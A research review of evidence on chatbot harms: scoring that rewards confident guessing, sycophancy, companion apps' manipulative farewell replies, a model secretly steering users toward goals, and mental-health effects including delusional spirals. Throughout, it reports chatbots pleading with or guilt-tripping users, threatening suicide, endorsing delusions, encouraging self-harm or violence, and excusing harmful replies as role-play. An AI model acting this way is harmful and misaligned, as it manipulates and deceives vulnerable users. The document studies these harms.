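The scoring system can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Suppose instead that a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and a declined question scored 0. The newer model would then score −56 per hundred questions and the older one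 −201, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer judging models by accuracy, the usual measure, would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the remedy improved every model's score. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when each error lost them 3 points, even though they had been told the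 rule, so they were still much too confident.

The argument about grading is persuasive but partly indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing raises test scores, and developers do choose between models by those scores, but they don't trace any false answer in a real conversation to the tests. They also concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Still, their work makes it hard for a company to argue that invented facts are unforeseeable, or that they are unavoidable, since a model can always decline to answer. A better defense is probably that a chatbot that declines half of all questions isn't much use, though this is less convincing for questions about sleeping tablets than for trivia, where it is reasonable.

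### Personas, memory and engagement

A character description changes a model's replies without further training. Dr. Hale's description encourages the false license claim. It also encourages a confident answer about the tablets, because a psychiatrist with thirty years of practice would rarely say that he doesn't know the dose.

A persona can also weaken the effect of training against harmful replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) read the written reasoning of a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba and found that it frequently justified harmful replies as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story, though the user may not have thought of it as a story.

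Users, as well as companies, write personas for chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who wrote "memory files" that gave the chatbot a name, a shared history and an anniversary date. An operator has more power than these users because it writes the system prompt. To find good test questions, the same researchers used a system prompt to push a Claude model into taking over people's decisions. A careless or cynical company could do much the same to a model it rents.

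Long conversations themselves make harmful replies more common, an effect that companies will miss if they test only short exchanges. Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, had newer models write the next reply, and used another model to judge the results. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of replies that supported delusions by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that expressed a personal bond by about 6, even after the researchers allowed for similar replies earlier in the chat. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

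Saved memory carries material from one conversation into the next, so it might have a similar effect, but there is less evidence for this. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases and has no evidence that it does so broadly. When Moore and colleagues replayed the logs to GPT-4o without a memory system, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behavior, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The missing memory and system prompts may account for some of that gap. But the researchers had also chosen the worst stretches of conversation to replay, and new replies to passages chosen that way will usually look better than the originals, even with the same setup.

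Engagement targets could produce emotional manipulation through the same process that produces sycophancy. In the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, any behavior, not just agreement, becomes more common if it is linked strongly enough with high reward. If a company rewarded its model for long sessions, and pleading with users to stay at bedtime lengthened sessions, training would favor pleading even if nobody had thought of it. A company would create a similar pressure if it only chose between finished versions of a model by how many users came back the next day. OpenAI checks usage patterns, among other things, when it tries a new version on a small number of users. The examples it gives of its reward signals do not include time spent in the app.

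### What the company chose and what emerged

Dr. Hale's plea could therefore have several causes, and Ruth cannot tell from her screen which is the right one. The system prompt might tell characters to keep users talking, in which case the company chose the behavior. Or the company might have rewarded long sessions or high ratings in training, in which case it chose the goal and the model learned the tactic. Or the model, given a character who "enjoys talking late into the night" and a lonely user, might have written what a needy man in a novel would say.

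Ruth's lawyer would look for the answer in discovery, by asking for the system prompt, the weights of the reward signals and the results of any tests before release. The GPT-4o episode is a case in which a company chose a goal and got a tactic it did not want. The difference between choosing a goal and choosing a tactic would matter a good deal if Ruth had to prove intent, but a negligence claim does not require that.

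The other two replies were also partly deliberate and partly accidental. The hobbyist created the psychiatrist character, and the wrong dose probably came from the model's training, but the operator decided to allow medical characters and to leave their answers unfiltered.

### What developers have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to hold back a model over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if trial users liked it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

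A larger improvement came that October. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that the company prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the behavior it wanted. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, scores rose from 0.507 to 0.976 out of 1 on a test of emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a mental health test. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic. But such a large gain within two months suggests that the August model's weaknesses were technically avoidable, which helps anyone arguing that a safer design was feasible.

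The replayed chat logs of Moore and colleagues also show uneven progress. Delusional behavior rose from 32.3% of replies with GPT-4-turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, against 13.2% for GPT-4-turbo. Its sycophancy rate, about 21%, was roughly the same as GPT-4-turbo's, so OpenAI had mostly reversed the increase in the models between them. Among Anthropic's models, the large Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond in 27.0% of replies, against 13.6% for the small Haiku 4.5. The judging model agreed with human coders about 78% of the time, so small differences mean little.

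Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In the knuckle example, subtracting 0.41 would bring the model back to agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy, but they have not tried it in practice. The correction also needs software that can recognize agreement, including tactful agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the software misses.

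More recently, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries," which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. A company that left out a safeguard like this would find it hard to argue that users would have disliked it.

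## How common is emotional manipulation, and does it change what users do?

Real companion apps send messages much like Dr. Hale's fictional plea at one in the morning. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, provides the most detailed evidence on what happens when a user says goodbye.

### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

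The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. They were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested Flourish and five other popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. After a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now," the researchers recorded the companion's reply. They repeated this 200 times on each app, for 1,200 farewells in all. Two of them then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

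- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies)
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user abandons it (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting that the user will miss something by going (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59.0% of its replies, Talkie in 57.0%, Replika in 31.0%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for the five apps was 37.4%. Flourish never used any of them, so a companion app can evidently respond to a goodbye without them. A plaintiff could cite Flourish as a safer feasible design, although it also differs from the other apps in that it focuses on mental health and sold no premium extras at the time.

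The apps' replies were real, but the user was a program told to keep the chat casual, and every conversation started fresh, so the audit can't show what a companion says to someone who has used it for months. It also doesn't measure how often users encounter these tactics. If people say goodbye in 11 to 23% of conversations and 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, the tactics would appear in about 4 to 9% of conversations. This is a rough guess because the goodbye rates come from Cleverbot and Flourish, not the five apps that used the tactics.

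### Do the tactics keep people talking?

To find out, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants to send a farewell. The software randomly chose Jessie's reply, which was either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. The researchers left out the rarest tactic, ignoring the farewell. After the reply, participants could press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

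All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. The most effective one hinted that the user would miss something: "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent another 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after a friendly goodbye, and stayed for another 98 seconds instead of 16.

Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the "before you go" message worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "before you go" message worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The message made people more curious but no more likely to think that continuing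 would be fun. The effect on staying is well established because participants were randomly assigned to messages. The explanation is less certain because it relies on people's later reports of their feelings.

Staying on an app for an extra 82 seconds is not an injury, and many of the people who stayed were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75.4% of them the user said again that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." Many others were polite, and some reassured Jessie. If an app company counted all these replies as engagement, its figures would include people's attempts to leave.

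A pop-up told the participants when to say goodbye. They had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and some may have kept typing because they thought the study required it. Ruth has talked to Dr. Hale every night for a week and wants to go to sleep. Guilt might affect her more than them because, as De Freitas and colleagues note, guilt usually depends on an established bond.

### How people judge the tactics

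In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with a companion from a fictional company and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. The table shows two of these ratings alongside the results of the Jessie experiment.

| Reply to the farewell | Later messages | Seconds stayed | Would quit the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 17 |
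| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 16 |
| Chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 31 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| "Before you go" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 17 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 37 |

The "before you go" message kept people longest. Participants found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit, warn others or want the company sued. Pleading and grabbing bothered people much more. Dr. Hale's plea resembles the "chatbot will suffer" message, which kept strangers to the chatbot for the shortest time of the five messages and made many of them want to quit.

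A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find its worst messages would therefore probably miss the most effective one. The ratings of legal responsibility are harder to interpret, and they don't determine whether a court would find the company liable. When asked separately whether the company should be liable, people gave an average rating of 58 even after the neutral goodbye, which suggests that many were reacting to the product or the question rather than the message.

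### Relationships that last for months

Chen and Hiniker (2026) looked at longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewing 16 young adults from seven countries who had dated an AI companion. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps such as Replika, and others had relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

Their companions usually kept conversations going by ending turns with follow-up questions and asking for reassurance. When one woman said good morning to her AI boyfriend and told him she loved him, he repeatedly asked whether she meant it. Another received phone notifications while visiting her human boyfriend, including "why are you with a person and not me right now?" In the worst case, a character threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with him. She said it frightened her even though she knew he wasn't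 real, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Arguments with a companion could also cost users money. One participant's companion would block her when they fought, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back and had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such tactics "relationship-based deceptive patterns," meaning interface designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships.

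The interviews suggest that these tactics can influence larger decisions than whether to keep chatting for another minute. One woman reconsidered deleting her app after an emotional farewell. But the same companion had earlier told her it might be good for her to go out and talk to people.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion apps are designed to hold on to their users. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because they saw chats but not system prompts or company plans. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the company may not have intended such behavior. The company did set the message limit, but there is no evidence that anyone planned the arguments to make users reach it.

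The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, so it cannot show how common any of this is. But it did record behavior that a 15-minute experiment could not produce.

### Testing models without people

A benchmark can cover far more models than an interview study, but its results depend heavily on the prompts. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of dark pattern. Three of those models judged all the answers and found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations.

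The category closest to emotional manipulation is "user retention," which means fostering a sense of friendship, especially in ways that misrepresent what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues chose prompts likely to produce the behavior, so these figures don't measure how common it is in ordinary chats. They also tested the models without the system prompts that companies add, and all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

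*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, expands the test to 2,088 samples in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models. Neither benchmark measures how the answers affect users.

### What agreement does to judgment

Sycophancy was the rarest pattern in DarkBench, at 13%, but the benchmark counted only dishonesty that reinforces a user's beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure, whether models approve of what users have done. It tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had said yes. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

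Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. Those who received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

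In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that was either approving or critical. The approving reply had about the same effect whether participants believed it came from an AI or a person, so labeling a chatbot as an AI may not protect its users. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

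All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more contrite rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral answers as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, made by having a model strip the validating language from its own replies. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologize, so the result does not refute Cheng and colleagues, but it does make the role of criticism look more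 important.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Participants in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they did not spend less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. The harms were small, although the study was short and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

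A chatbot can also mislead people about facts by agreeing with them, even if everything it says is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. If a chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's guess, it never gives her a reason to doubt it. Both an ordinary GPT model and a deliberately sycophantic version made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. Random examples of the true rule worked better because some contradicted what people expected.

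The effect on confidence does not always appear. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four chatbot personas, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Participants' confidence in their opinions rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale after they talked to the chatbot, but the average rise did not differ significantly between personas. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful.

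The experiments provide stronger evidence that people like being agreed with than that it damages their judgment. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. A company that removes sycophancy may therefore lose some users to a competitor that keeps it.

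### Can a chatbot with a hidden goal change what people do?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effects of models that promote a particular aim, which none of the sycophantic chatbots did. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

Each participant began by rating their opinion from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they decided how to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third of participants then read information cards that favored one option. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, during which the model secretly tried to move them toward one option. Under "explicit steering," the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering," it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive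 anyone or invent information.

Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, invest a small bonus in their chosen fund or give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterward.

The model was most effective in finance, where both versions changed more minds than the cards did and persuaded more people to invest their bonus. On public policy, both versions were better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to sign petitions, but not at getting them to donate. In health, only the explicitly steered model changed more minds than the cards, and neither version had a significant effect on behavior. The model's safety training may have held it back in health, where participants also found it more repetitive and the cards were unusually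 persuasive.

Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy questions, even though their existing opinions strengthened less often. But these comparisons pooled the conditions instead of comparing conversations with cards within each country. They show that people in India responded differently to the studies, but not necessarily that the AI influenced them more or less.

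Akbulut and colleagues also had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate people (explicit steering) and in 8.8% when it was only given a goal (non-explicit steering). A company that gives its chatbot a sales target would therefore find it difficult to call such tactics unforeseeable.

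More cues did not reliably bring more success. On public policy, the two versions changed opinions at about the same rate, although one used far more cues. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

A transcript full of guilt trips is good evidence of process harm but weak evidence that the user gave in. A transcript without manipulation doesn't prove that the user was unaffected, either. Part of the model's advantage over a card may be that it can answer a person's particular doubts in conversation.

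The researchers also simulated participants in policy conversations, and the model used manipulative cues more often with them than with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about the farewell audit, in which GPT-4o played the user. Studies with real people are limited because researchers cannot ethically try to cause participants serious harm. DeepMind's participants risked a few dollars on fictional products, and none of the nine studies involved companionship, romance or mental health.

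## Does prolonged emotional use of chatbots damage mental health?

Ruth was recently widowed and sleeping badly before she opened the app. Suppose that after six months of nightly chats with Dr. Hale she is lonelier and no longer phones her sister. The app may have caused this, but so may grief, and loneliness may be what kept her on the app. The experiments on farewells and flattery measured a few extra minutes of chatting and small shifts in opinion. Showing lasting damage is much harder because researchers have to rule out the other explanations.

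One problem is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect came first, as when distress drives someone to a chatbot. Another is selection, because if researchers recruit people who already believe a chatbot hurt them, the results may not hold for anyone else. A count of harmed users also means little without a base rate, the number who would have become ill anyway. The Depression Center cites RAND, a research institute, as finding that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, also most often begins at those ages. So even if chatbots were harmless, about a fifth of the people that age who develop psychosis would have asked one about their mental health, and probably more, since people who feel unwell have more reason to ask.

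### The chat logs of 19 users

Chat logs are the best record of what a chatbot wrote but weak evidence of its effects on users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot confirms or extends them. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed AI sentience. One of the users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

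The researchers drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, then had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The labels are about as reliable as those in DelusionEval. Two researchers also checked each message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts.

Sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's text, or more than 70% according to a chart caption. Both figures depend on a broad definition that includes summarizing what the user has just written, which a good therapist also does. Such summaries appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

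The logs contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts about other people in 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases. (One passage of the paper gives 17%, possibly a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.) One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

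Conversations ran more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, but people already deeply involved may also have been more likely to bring it up.

None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group and, for most participants, no diagnosis or medical history. The logs prove that a widely sold product repeatedly endorsed delusions, which matters to whether a company took reasonable care, but they cannot show whether these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

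Among the chats where the researchers could identify the model, most were with GPT-4o, so the logs are also a poor guide to newer products. When Moore and colleagues replayed parts of the chats to other models for DelusionEval, the share of replies that facilitated harm ranged from zero for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort to 11.6% for a version of Grok 4.20.

### What psychiatrists wrote down

Clinical records contain clinicians' observations and show how many patients the cases were drawn from. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region from September 2022 to June 2025. Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026) reports that they looked for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and common misspellings of both, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have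 harmed 38 of these patients, about 0.07% of everyone in the records. The most common problems were delusions (11 cases), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness.

The true number could be much higher, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. In *New research*, Aarhus University's statement about the study, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg." He says that a causal link is difficult to prove, but that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That warning seems reasonable as advice to patients, since a doctor can recommend caution on weaker evidence than a court needs to award damages.

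In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes made a relevant mention of AI. In 28 of these cases, or 0.013% of all the patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

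Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that clinicians ask more about a patient's recent life when the illness is new.

The researchers also sorted these 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play. In 18 it was an "amplifier" that made existing symptoms worse, and in six it became the object of the delusion. Only in three was it a "catalyst" that brought on symptoms in someone previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. The records therefore give more support to the idea that chatbots aggravate psychosis than that they cause it, although the sorting scheme has not been clinically validated.

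Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing is weak evidence against that model, because more than half of the study period fell after its release and far more people were using chatbots by then.

Single case reports show how hard it is to work out the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his time online had grown from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with an AI program. The chatbot use may have slowed his recovery, but it cannot have caused the illness, which came first. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated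 by a chatbot*, the clinicians regarded the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

### What "AI psychosis" means

News reports often call such cases "AI psychosis," which is not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, explains that the term describes reports in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened during continuing use of a chatbot, and concludes that the evidence cannot establish that one caused the other. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because psychosis usually also involves symptoms such as hallucinations or disorganized speech, which a chat log may not reveal.

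Psychiatrists have a plausible account of how a chatbot could worsen a user's mental health. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and heavy use interact with the model's sycophancy and tendency to invent facts. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), takes its name from the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two close people. In such a case, a frightened user might suggest that neighbors are watching him. The chatbot agrees, he returns with more conviction and new details, and the chatbot builds on those. This account has some support because training makes models agree with users, but Olisaeloka and colleagues call their version provisional.

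The label may also draw attention away from more ordinary harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people as problems that can develop over days or weeks even if no message looks unsafe. Ruth's case would be an example. A clinician looking for delusions would find nothing wrong with her, even if she were sleeping four hours a night.

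### Rare events in very large numbers

AI companies can count rare events that hospitals and volunteer studies would miss. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so these rates come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

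Detecting rare conditions is error-prone, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test gives the right answer 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 people. Only about one in a hundred of the people it flags will be ill. Without the error rates of OpenAI's software, outsiders can't tell whether it is overcounting for this reason or undercounting by missing people who express themselves indirectly.

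Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT had caused the crises. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would be suicidal or manic in any given week whatever software they used. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use it. The counts are still relevant to liability, because a company that has published them can't easily argue that it didn't expect people in crisis to use its product.

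The Anthropic-led study by Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations rather than following people. The researchers used software that let them avoid reading users' chats, and rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential," the potential to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140. If people had 100 million conversations a day with AI assistants and the same rate applied to all of them, 76,000 a day would have this severe potential.

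The 76,000 conversations would have harmed fewer than 76,000 people, because one user may account for many of them and a conversation that could mislead someone may not do so. Sharma and colleagues did find some signs of real effects. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude confirmed, and others regretted sending personal messages it had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me." But the study cannot show how often this happens, because people don't usually tell a chatbot how things turned out.

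Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The researchers do not know whether the model, the users or the kind of person who sends feedback had changed. Users tended to rate such conversations highly.

Several of the rates from records and usage data look alike, but they measure different things.

| Source | Rate | What it counts | Out of |
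|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | 0.07% | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed | Psychiatric patients in one Danish region over almost three years |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Mental health patients at one US center over more than three years |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | People with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | ChatGPT users in one week |
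| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations |

Bergson and colleagues' figure counts patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to worsen, while OpenAI's counts users who may be ill for any reason. Neither figure really confirms the other, although Bergson and colleagues write that theirs "converges" with OpenAI's.

### A year with Character.AI

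Surveying the same people over time can at least show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start later tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. Those who were still heavily involved at the second survey reported lower well-being, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which explained most of the link between heavy involvement and lower well-being.

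This pattern fits the idea that companions displace friends, but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who lost a job that year might have felt worse, seen fewer people and turned to the app as a result. The statistical links were also weak, and almost two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

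### Trials that assigned people to chatbots

Randomized trials deal with reverse causation by assigning people to treatments at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

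The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, like those in the surveys, although the researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start.

The randomly assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. At equal amounts of use, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did. People who used either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use. Participants as a whole became a little less lonely and saw other people a little less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so a change of season could explain both changes. Participants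 used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every night.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomized something close to emotional manipulation. They found a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship, for example by expressing feelings or claiming lived experience. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

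Participants initially found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Meanwhile, their attachment grew. People who had talked to the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to mild forms of dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already somewhat warm.

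The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for participants' psychological or social health. Greater attachment without any benefit is a reason for concern, but an increase of a few points in sadness at the end of a chat is much less serious than an illness. The increase also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

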